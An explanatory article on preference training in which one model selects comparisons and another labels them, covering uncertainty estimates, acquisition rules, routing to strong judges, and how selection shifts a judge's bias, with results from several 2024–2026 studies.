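# Preference training in which one model picks the comparisons and another labels them

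## How a preference loop runs without people

Preference training adjusts a language model toward the answers that people like better. In each comparison, a labeller sees a prompt with two candidate answers and says which one is better. Developers gather thousands of comparisons and use them to train the policy, the model that will answer users. When the labellers are people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

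An automated preference loop can run without people. One model, the selector, chooses which comparisons to label, and another, the judge, labels them. The people whose preferences the loop should learn, its target population, then influence it only through whatever human data went into the two models beforehand.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers compare answers because scoring them is harder. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. A training algorithm still needs a number for each answer, and the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

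P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1. The gap is 1, so A wins the comparison with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

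A reward model is a network that learns such scores from labelled comparisons. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label it received. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B, so the more surprising label, B, changes the scores more. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

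Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The policy's probabilities then act as an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely.

### One round of the loop

Published loops differ in their details, but a round usually goes like this:

1. One or more models write candidate answers to each prompt in a batch. In Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, the policy writes twenty per prompt.
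2. The selector, usually a reward model, predicts a score for every answer and estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
3. An acquisition rule, the formula that ranks or draws comparisons for labelling, picks the pairs. Twenty answers make 190 possible pairs, and AERO uses at most one of them.
4. The judge says which answer in each chosen pair is better.
5. The selector retrains on the labels gathered so far. The policy trains on them too, either in the same round or once the dataset is complete.

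The process then repeats with a new batch, because the policy changes as it trains and old labels give little information about its new behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys.

The answer generator, selector, judge and policy need not be four separate models. In AERO, the policy generates the candidates. Under DPO, the policy can also act as the selector, using its implicit reward, as in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol in which one group of judges picks the prompts by the spread of their scores and labels the pairs by the average. A less obvious overlap occurs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*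 (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), where the selector and judge differ greatly in size but both come from the Qwen 3 family, as do some of the models that wrote the answers.

### What the selector's uncertainty measures

Collecting more labels reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data, but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from answers that are close in quality or from people who disagree. People often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between human labellers at 60% to 75%.

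The usual way to tell the two apart is to use an ensemble, which is a set of reward models, or of small output networks on top of one shared model, that start from different random weights. Suppose an ensemble of four compares answers A and B. If all four members put the chance that A wins at 0.5, they agree that the pair is a toss-up, and a label would teach them little. If two members put it at 0.9 and two at 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but half of the members must be badly wrong, so a label would help.

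Melo and colleagues turn this into a formula using entropy, a measure of unpredictability that peaks when the probability is 0.5. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the members' separate predictions. The difference is the epistemic part. For the four toss-ups it is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, and for the split ensemble it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Singhal and colleagues also use the members' average entropy as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. They discard any pair for which it exceeds 0.6, which for a single prediction means a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The filter brought a small gain late in training.

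If all four members instead output 0.95, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is small, so neither gives the selector a reason to request a label. The target population may still prefer B, but the calculation would not detect this because the ensemble measures only how far its members differ from one another. The members learn from the same labels and often share most of their network, so they can easily make the same mistake. A blind spot is a kind of comparison on which a model is both wrong and confident.

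### How models took over the labelling

Selection was automated before labeling. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to use, and sent people the pairs on which the predictors' outputs varied most. Contractors answered in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers called their selection rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

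The same paper also included comparison runs in which a program answered each query by checking which clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. Researchers call such a source of labels an oracle. The term fitted here because the task's own reward defined the right answer.

Language tasks have no such score, but *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, still replaced people with a language model for part of the labelling. People continued to label comparisons for helpfulness, while a feedback model labelled the harmlessness comparisons, which crowdworkers had previously done. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same. Manning, the publisher of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes this in its chapter summary as the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says that AI feedback became the default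 after some early debate about whether it worked.

Researchers working on active preference learning for language models then combined automated selection with automated labelling, and still called the labeller an "oracle". Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 because the number of experiments made human labelling impractical, and Melikidze and colleagues state that they do not aim to replace human judgments fully. These are sensible reasons for a research design, but the oracle is another model, and its labels are right only as far as the target population would agree with them.

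Three arrangements are therefore in use, and they support different conclusions.

A model can select the comparisons while people label them. Melo and colleagues tested this on two existing datasets of human preferences between summaries, one built on Reddit posts and the other on news articles. When their selector chose a pair, it received the label that a person had already given. It needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news data.

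A model can also label comparisons that no selector chose, as the feedback model did in *Constitutional AI*. In this setup, the labeling model's errors still enter the training data, but no uncertainty estimate determines which comparisons it labels.

When models both pick and label the comparisons, a model often evaluates the result as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their loop needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The labels came from a simulator of human choices, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator scored the finished policies, so the tenfold reduction applies to learning the simulator's preferences. They argue that the result should transfer to people to some extent because the simulator is much larger than the policies it trains,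 which makes its choices more complex than anything those policies could produce. This is a reason to try the method with human labellers, but it doesn't show that the same reduction would occur with them.

### Full loops and routing

Some systems that look like automated loops never retrain the selector. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model once, on about 6,800 comparisons, and then froze it. While the policy trains, the reward model handles the pairs it is sure about and passes the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The verdict is used in the current policy update but not to retrain the reward model, so this is routing rather than a full loop. Xu and colleagues note that returning the new labels to the reward model would make a "full active learning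 cycle".

Routing uncertain comparisons to the judge can make the labels more accurate. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons with reference answers, the reward model alone reached 87.3% accuracy. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of comparisons to the judge raised that to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% when the same number were chosen at random.

Under routing, a wrong verdict distorts one policy update but doesn't change the selector, which keeps its existing blind spots. In a full loop, the selector trains on the wrong verdict. This shifts its scores and therefore its uncertainty, which changes the comparisons it picks in the next round.

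AERO mixes the two. It is a full loop because its ensemble retrains on the oracle's labels, but when the ensemble's members mostly agree on a pair, the ensemble labels it instead of the oracle. Singhal and colleagues use the ensemble's labels to train only the policy, because training the ensemble on its own guesses would gradually corrupt its reward estimates. This is a good precaution, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels from the oracle. The oracle in their experiments was a fixed reward model, and they leave tests with real human feedback to future work.

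### Why developers automate both steps

Preference loops use a model as the judge largely because it costs less than human labelers. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, 60,000 comparisons would cost at least $60,000 with human labelers and under $600 with a model. Models also label faster, which matters when training updates often. The algorithm of Asghari and colleagues can update after every batch of 64 prompts, or more than 3,000 times over 200,000 prompts. If a team of people had to label each batch, the loop would spend most of its time waiting for them.

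Selecting comparisons is still useful when labels are cheap, because the better judges are slow. Running DeepSeek-R1 on every comparison in RewardBench took Xu and colleagues 1,113 seconds, against 107 for the reward model alone. Developers who use a strong judge as the labeller end up limiting how many comparisons they send it.

The cheaper labels also have a different kind of error. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has the reverse. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but bias remains, so a judge that favours confident answers over correct ones will still do so at the sixty-thousandth comparison. This may partly explain why, by Lambert's account, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

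If the judge consistently mislabels some kind of comparison in the same direction, the selector learns the same error when it retrains on those labels. Disagreement within the ensemble then falls, so the acquisition rule stops picking comparisons of that kind, and the policy learns to write the answers that both models reward. All of the loop's own metrics improve as this happens. The loop can also start in this state if the selector and judge learned the same mistake from similar training data, or if the judge favours answers from its own model family. A member of the target population might spot the problem in a minute, but none of the five steps involves one. The main problem for anyone who builds or audits such a loop is detecting when both models are wrong.

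## Choosing which comparisons to label

An acquisition rule combines an estimate of the selector's uncertainty with a formula that uses the estimate to choose pairs. Researchers have tried many combinations, with mixed results. Choosing the pairs for which the model's predictions are most uncertain clearly beat random selection in some experiments, made no difference in others, and produced worse policies in one large comparison. Differences in how the labels were used explain much of this variation. Labels can be used to replace doubtful predictions, train a reward model or train a policy, and the best pair for one of these uses can be close to useless for another.

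### Two ways to estimate uncertainty

Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble from 20 small networks on top of one frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model, and each network scores every answer. The mean of the 20 scores is the predicted reward. Their standard deviation, multiplied by 1 or 2, is the half-width of an interval around the mean. The loop trains only the small networks, so the estimate takes little compute.

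Measuring the networks' disagreement about each answer's score separately can overstate their uncertainty about a comparison. Suppose one network gives two answers scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 11 and 12. Both networks predict the same winner with the same probability, because only the gap between the scores matters, yet the standard deviation for each answer is 5. Melikidze and colleagues address this by adding a training penalty that pulls scores toward zero. Another penalty keeps each network's weights close to their random starting values, so that the 20 networks don't all settle on the same solution. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the probability that A beats B, which stays the same when both scores shift by the same amount.

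Xu and colleagues also work with whole pairs, but they use a single model. Their reward model ends in a Gaussian-process head, a layer that keeps a record of which kinds of input the training data covered. For each pair it computes an uncertainty u:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the pair, Σ is a matrix built from the same descriptions of all the training pairs, and λ sets how strongly φᵀΣφ affects u. This product is small when the training data contained many similar pairs and grows as pairs become less familiar, so u starts at 1 and rises with it. The model then divides its predicted reward gap by u, which moves the win probability for unfamiliar pairs toward 0.5. A gap of 2 gives a win probability of 0.88 when u is 1, and 0.81 when u is 1.4. The head needs only one pass through one network, whereas an ensemble of full-size models needs a pass for each member.

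### What each rule picks

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and only one comparison between them can be labeled. The selector gives A a mean reward of 2.5 with an interval from 2.0 to 3.0, B a mean of 2.0 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.5, and C a mean of 0 with an interval from −1.5 to 1.5. By these estimates, A is probably best and C is certainly worst, but how bad C is remains very uncertain.

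| Rule | What it looks for | A–B | A–C | B–C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference certainty | Largest gap between mean rewards | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | A–C |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible win probabilities | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.48 | B–C |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | always | never | never | A–B |
| DRTS | One possible best answer and one possible worst | never | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8 | usually A–C |
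| DeltaUCB | Highest plausible win probability | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.98 | A–C |
| Remaining uncertainty | Gap whose interval reaches furthest past zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | A–B |

Preference certainty, from Muldrew and colleagues, selects the pairs with the largest predicted gap, without using the intervals. The aim is to catch confident mistakes. *CoAct* (2026) describes its preference-certainty baseline as taking the pairs with the *lowest* certainty, which is the opposite rule, so readers may want to check how later papers implement it.

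InfoMax picks the pair with the greatest joint uncertainty. B's probability of beating C ranges from 0.98 in B's best case, with rewards of 2.5 and −1.5, to 0.50 in its worst, with both rewards at 1.5, a difference of 0.48. The reward gap between A and C is just as uncertain, but A has the higher reward even in its worst case, so its win probability ranges only from 0.62 to 0.99.

Double Thompson sampling draws a random score for each answer from within its interval and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different answer scores highest. A scores highest in seven draws out of eight, B in the rest, and C in none, so the rule picks A and B for labeling. (The table leaves out the random second answer that the rule uses after too many repeats.) The method comes from research on bandit problems, where the aim is to find the best option without wasting many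 trials on bad ones. MaxMinLCB, a related rule that compares worst cases instead of random draws, also picks A and B here.

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) changes one step, using the second draw to pick the *lowest*-scoring answer. DeltaUCB reaches a similar result without randomness by choosing the pair in which one answer's best case is furthest above the other's worst case. Melikidze and colleagues introduced both methods.

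The last row is a rule from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). It subtracts the estimated reward gap from the half-width of the interval around it. For A and C, this gives 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5. The negative result means that the winner is already settled despite the interval's width.

The table omits entropy because entropy is used to choose prompts rather than pairs of answers. It is estimated by sampling several answers to a prompt and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities under the policy. A high value means the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Each prompt gets only one value, so entropy can't be used to choose between the pairs A–B and A–C.

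### Overruling a doubtful prediction

When a router sends an uncertain pair to a judge, the judge's label only has to be right where the reward model is wrong. Uncertainty is a good way to choose these pairs if it predicts the reward model's errors. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty, u, rose on both benchmarks.

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 91.6% accuracy, against 89.1% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. The reward model alone scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%, so the uncertainty rule achieved about 86% of the improvement from using DeepSeek-R1 on every pair, with fewer than half of the calls. RM-Bench is a harder set of 11,943 comparisons in which style is often a misleading cue. Sending 44.1% of its pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% when the pairs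 were chosen by uncertainty, and to 77.1% when they were chosen at random. Most of the gain came from maths and code, where the reward model had been weakest.

Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer to label. The 1,270 uncertain RewardBench pairs brought the total running time to 609 seconds, compared with 541 seconds for the same number of random pairs. With a stricter threshold, uncertainty routing took 540 seconds and still reached 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for random routing in the same time.

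Safety is the exception on RewardBench. With 42.5% of pairs routed to the judge, random routing scored 91.6% in that category and uncertainty routing 90.0%. Random routing was also slightly ahead with 24.1% routed. The reward model may be confident when it makes safety errors, in which case a threshold on u would never send those pairs to the judge, and finding them would take a different kind of measurement. But random routing's lead could easily be luck. It also scored higher than sending every safety pair to DeepSeek-R1, which scored 91.1%. The pattern also doesn't appear on RM-Bench, where uncertainty routing scored 92.7% on safety and random routing 91.6%.

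The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult requests. Its win rate was 28.1% with no routing, 28.5% with 17.5% of pairs routed at random, and 29.8% with the most uncertain 18.3% routed. Unlike RewardBench and RM-Bench, Arena-Hard has no reference labels, and none of the three measures what a particular target population would prefer.

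### Training a reward model

A label is useful for training a reward model only if it improves the model's predictions on other pairs, so a pair the model is very uncertain about can still be a poor choice. Pairs are labeled in batches because retraining after every label would take too much compute. If the model is especially uncertain about one kind of prompt, a batch chosen by uncertainty fills up with nearly identical pairs, and labels after the first few add little.

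Melo and colleagues found this when they ranked pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and on the Reddit summaries the rule did no better than random selection. Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term for diversity:

score = U + β × H

U is the epistemic uncertainty about the pair, H is the entropy of the set of selected prompts with this prompt added, and β balances the two. To estimate H, the method maps every prompt to a language model's internal representation of it and counts the selected prompts nearby. The fewer there are, the higher the estimate. The method updates these counts after every pick but keeps U fixed until the batch is complete, because updating U would require retraining the ensemble.

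With this term, nearly all the prompts in each batch were distinct for most of training. This version of the rule produced the 33% and 68% savings in human labels reported above. On the Reddit data, the saving stayed between 31% and 33% as the underlying language model grew from 7 billion to 140 billion parameters. These results are the best evidence for active selection in the studies discussed here, because people supplied both the training labels and the test labels. The results cover only summaries, though, and Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy with the resulting reward model. They also warn that nonsensical prompts could look valuable if they are scattered through otherwise empty regions.

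Zhao and Jun argue that if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair, labels should go to near-ties, where the sign of the reward gap is still in doubt. Most theoretical work on choosing comparisons instead tries to narrow the intervals wherever they are wide. In their example, d unrelated comparisons all have a reward gap of 1 except one, whose gap is a small number ε. Their analysis gives a number of labels on the order of d/ε² for a rule that selects wide intervals, and d + 1/ε² for their own rule. With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

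About half of those 200 labels would go to the single near-tie, which is also the comparison where a wrong answer matters least. The proof also assumes that each label is an independent random draw from the true preferences. Asking different people about the same pair comes close to this, but if a judge returns the same verdict each time, repeating the question adds no information. Small biases can also change a judge's verdict most easily on near-ties, which is a reason to use selection rules that allow for judge bias. Zhao and Jun report better reward-model accuracy on real preference data, but don't establish how much this improves the policy trained on the reward model.

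### Training a policy

Muldrew and colleagues made the early case for selecting pairs with a policy's own implicit reward. DPO weights the update from each pair by 1 / (1 + e^g), where g is the implicit reward's predicted gap in favour of the answer that the labeller chose. The weight is 0.5 when the policy predicts no gap, 0.05 when it favours the chosen answer by 3, and 0.95 when it favours the rejected answer by 3. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest updates, and selecting pairs by preference certainty, the size of the predicted gap, is meant to find them.

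This only works if the policy's confidence is misplaced fairly often. A well-calibrated model with a predicted gap of 3 would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the average weight of such pairs would be 0.09, far less than that of a toss-up pair. Early in training, the implicit reward is far from calibrated. Muldrew and colleagues examined the pairs their rule had picked and found many on which the policy confidently disagreed with the labeller.

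They tested the rule on two models with fewer than a billion parameters, one completing film reviews and the other summarising Reddit posts, and repeated each run with nine random seeds. On the film reviews, preference certainty had a win rate of 82% after 256 labels, against 76% for random selection. After 768 labels, the win rates were 90% and 88%. On the summaries, they were 60% and 56% after 512 labels. Selecting by entropy alone gave results hardly different from random selection. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and decided the win rates, so the experiment shows that the models learned GPT-4's preferences faster. The result is mainly of historical interest, because the evaluation was circular and the result has not held up well on newer models.

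*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested the version of the rule that filters prompts by entropy and then picks pairs by predicted gap, using four newer policies with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, from a small classifier to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently raise win rates over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The paper's explanation is that modern models need little steering and that a policy's own fresh answers already make informative pairs.

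The only benefit Oh and colleagues found from active selection was stability. When Gemma-2B, the most fragile policy, was trained for harmlessness on random pairs labeled by one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. They tested only this one selection rule, so their title is somewhat broader than their experiments can support.

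### The ActiveUltraFeedback comparison

Melikidze and colleagues ran the widest comparison of rules and found much larger differences between them. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt in a standard dataset of about 60,000. For each prompt, an acquisition rule picked two of the 30 answers. Every prompt contributed exactly one pair, so the experiment tests only the choice of answers, not the choice of prompts.

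The judge, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The judge was also one of the 30 models that wrote the answers. Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

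They tested the policies on maths problems, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The table gives the policies' mean gain over the starting model's average of 0.506. The reward models' gains are over a starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers.

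| Rule | Policy gain | Reward-model gain | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

InfoMax and double Thompson sampling both trained worse policies than random pairs, for different reasons that the last two columns show. Large recent models wrote consistently good answers, so the selector was confident about them. Answers from small older models varied more in quality, so the selector was less certain about them and InfoMax kept choosing them. Its average preferred answer was barely better than the average *rejected* answer among random pairs, so much of the DPO training taught the policy to imitate mediocre text.

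Double Thompson sampling paired excellent answers with other excellent answers. The paired answers differed by only 0.27 on a five-point scale, so the labels gave a policy little to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB gave the policy a good answer to move toward and a clearly worse one to move away from, and the judge scored only two answers per prompt. A baseline that had the judge score all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst gained slightly less, +0.111.

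A reward model also has to rank poor answers, so InfoMax's choices hurt it much less. Its score with InfoMax differs from its score with random pairs by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling did worse than both, presumably because its reward model was trained on few bad answers.

The headline gains of DRTS and DeltaUCB should be discounted somewhat. Over five random seeds, their mean policy gains were +0.114 and +0.101, still more than double the gain for random pairs. But their reward-model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about level with the +0.278 for random pairs in the main comparison. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for a large part of the policy gains. Without it, the policy gains in the table become +0.083 for DRTS, +0.067 for DeltaUCB and +0.036 for random pairs. The large-gap rules still lead on the remaining tests, which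 don't depend on a model's preferences, but by a smaller margin.

The training algorithm also matters. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs improved to +0.123 with IPO and +0.166 with SimPO, while DRTS reached +0.158 and +0.181. The SimPO difference is no bigger than the typical variation between seeds. InfoMax remained a bad choice, and under IPO its policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the maths problems.

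The pool of answers probably explains much of the contrast with Oh and colleagues' results. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, its gain dropped from +0.112 to +0.017. With answers from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090. Large-gap rules need bad answers to choose from. In a loop where the current policy writes all the candidates, most will be similar in quality, so there may be few large gaps.

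One baseline raises doubts about how much the selector and judge contributed. It always paired an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and labeled the larger model's answer the winner. It used no uncertainty estimate and no judge, yet its policy gain under DPO was +0.137, the highest of all. The same pairs produced a poor reward model (+0.100) and did worse than random pairs under IPO and SimPO, so this baseline can't generally replace a loop of selection and judging. Still, it suggests that much of DPO's gain from DRTS and DeltaUCB comes from a reliable difference in quality between the paired answers, and little from any further information about preferences.

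### What speaks for each rule

Random selection requires no extra computation and doesn't depend on the accuracy of the selector's estimates. It also picks comparisons that the selector is confidently wrong about in proportion to how often they occur in the pool, which none of the uncertainty rules guarantees. Because random selection has often matched more elaborate methods, a gain from active selection reported without a random baseline is weak evidence that the method helps.

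Epistemic uncertainty is the obvious choice for routing, because the router has to find comparisons the reward model is likely to get wrong, and their variety doesn't matter. When the labels will train a reward model in batches, epistemic uncertainty should be combined with a diversity term. BAL-PM is the best-supported way to do this, at least for data similar to the summaries it was tested on. The only reason to use InfoMax is its small and uncertain lead in reward-model scores, and it should not be used to choose the pairs that train a policy.

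DRTS and DeltaUCB suit DPO with a mixed pool of strong and weak answer models and a limited labelling budget. In the main comparison, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. They reduce only the labelling, because the 30 models still have to write all their answers first. Writing the answers for the full set of prompts took an estimated 600 GPU-hours, while the selection loop took 32. DRTS adds some variety through its random draws, while DeltaUCB always makes the same choice for the same intervals. Both tend to send the judge pairs that the selector can already rank, so the label will usually confirm the selector's prediction. This produces clean training data but gives the loop few chances to expose errors in the selector's ranking.

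Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find the best answer, as they were designed to. This is useful when the loop has to return one good answer, but much less useful when it has to produce training pairs. Preference certainty is easy to add to DPO because it needs no ensemble, and it may stabilize a fragile model, but the evidence that it saves labels comes from a 2024 experiment with two small models. Little evidence supports using entropy alone. Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule makes the most sense when the goal is the reward model's ranking itself and many different people supply the labels.

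A loop could use one rule to choose diverse, uncertain pairs for training the selector and another to choose pairs with large gaps for training the policy, but it would have to split the labelling budget between them. None of these studies tested that arrangement, although their results suggest it.

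## Choosing a judge and testing it on the selected comparisons

Developers often choose a judge for its average agreement with people on a benchmark or a random sample of comparisons. In a preference loop, the judge labels a different mix, because the acquisition rule picks some kinds of comparison more often than others. A judge with no overall bias on the original mix can have a large bias on the selected mix.

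### How selection changes a judge's bias

Suppose half of a pool consists of coding questions and half of requests for advice. Compared with the target population, the judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points more often on coding questions and 10 points less often on requests for advice, so its average bias toward longer answers is zero over the pool. If the selector takes 80% of its pairs from the coding half, the average bias becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6 points. Labels from the same judge now train the reward model to favor longer answers more than people do.

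Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give the general formula:

b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(Z) − 1) δ(Z) X(Z)]

- Z is a comparison, with its two answers in a fixed order.
- ν is the reference distribution, the mix of comparisons on which developers tested the judge. E_ν is an average over that mix.
- ξ is the acquired distribution, the mix that the selector picks.
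- δ(Z) is the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the target population's.
- X(Z) lists the differences between the two answers in the features that the reward model uses, such as length.
- ω(Z) is the frequency of a comparison in the acquired mix divided by its frequency in the reference mix.
- b_ν and b_ξ are the averages of δ(Z) × X(Z) over the reference mix and the acquired mix.

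In the example, the longer answer comes first in every pair and X is 1. Coding questions make up 80% of the selected pairs and 50% of the pool, so their ω is 1.6, while requests for advice have an ω of 0.4. The reference bias b_ν is zero. The reweighting term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−10) = 6 points, as before.

The formula multiplies the judge's error, δ, by the feature difference, X, so a judge that makes the same error on every comparison can still become more harmful when selection changes the mix of comparisons. In one of Du and colleagues' constructed examples, the judge favours the first answer by 10 points on all three kinds of comparison, whose feature differences are 3, 2 and −1. When these kinds make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the mix, the average of δX is zero. With equal shares, it is 0.13, which pushes the learned reward away from people's preferences.

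A calibrated judge's errors can still correlate with length or tone, and its calibration may not hold on a different mix of comparisons. Calibration means that when the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, A is better about 70% of the time on the reference mix. This limits the judge's average error at each level of confidence.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that a judge's agreement with people can transfer badly to new data. An automated judge of short stories had agreed strongly with human annotators in its original setting. On story pairs from newer models, it preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. For DeepSeek's models, people leaned towards the non-reasoning V3, while the judge chose the reasoning model R1 in 95.0% of cases. This shift was caused by newer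 stories rather than an acquisition rule, but a loop that picks unusual comparisons runs the same risk.

### Selecting comparisons with the bias in mind

Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), takes the judge's bias into account when it picks the comparisons. In statistics, a nuisance is a quantity that researchers must estimate although they have no interest in it, here the judge's deviation from people. The method first models people and the judge together:

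P(a person prefers the first answer) = σ(X·θ)

P(the judge prefers the first answer) = σ(X·θ + W·a)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a score gap into a probability, and θ holds the weight people give each feature. W describes how the judge tends to deviate, and a sets how strongly it deviates. Developers learn W from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge labelled, then estimate θ and a from the new labels.

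The next step is to work out how much a set of judge labels would reveal about θ. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and the judge may have its own taste for length. A label in favour of the longer answer could then reflect people's taste or the judge's, and NAOD discounts such ambiguous information:

effective information = I − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

I is the information that the labels seem to carry about people's preferences, D is their information about the judge's deviation, and C measures the overlap. These are generally matrices, but they can also be single numbers. If I = 10, D = 10 and C = 8, the remaining information about people's preferences is 10 − 8²/10 = 3.6, so almost two thirds of the apparent information is lost. If W and X are identical, the judge's labels add nothing and only human labels help.

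Finally, NAOD weights the remaining information by its effect on the policy. If the candidate answers hardly differ on a feature, an error about that feature barely changes which answers the policy gives, so information about it gets little weight. The method searches for the batch with the lowest expected policy loss, ½ tr(G × effective information⁻¹), where G measures how sensitive the policy is to each part of the reward and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

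Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They used archived labels from 17 judges and tried 15 budget settings, ranging from 32 to 512 new human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Proxy regret measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward falls short of the one implied by a reward fitted to separate human votes. They calculated proxy regret without training a language model. The accuracy column gives the share of held-out human votes that the learned reward predicted correctly.

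| Selection method | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design without the adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjustment cut proxy regret by 29%, and selecting by predictive entropy was worse than collecting no new labels. But accuracy ranged only from 57.10% to 58.27% across the selection methods, and NAOD's lead over random selection was 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Du and colleagues point out that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so it misses improvements in the probabilities. Those improvements would hardly affect a loop that uses the reward mainly to pick winners.

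The method also needs a lot of earlier data. To learn W and the reward features, Du and colleagues used 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, almost 17 times the largest budget of new human labels. With too little earlier data, NAOD can do worse than the unadjusted design. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels, it did worse with 240 or 480 earlier comparisons, about the same with 960, and better with 1,920.

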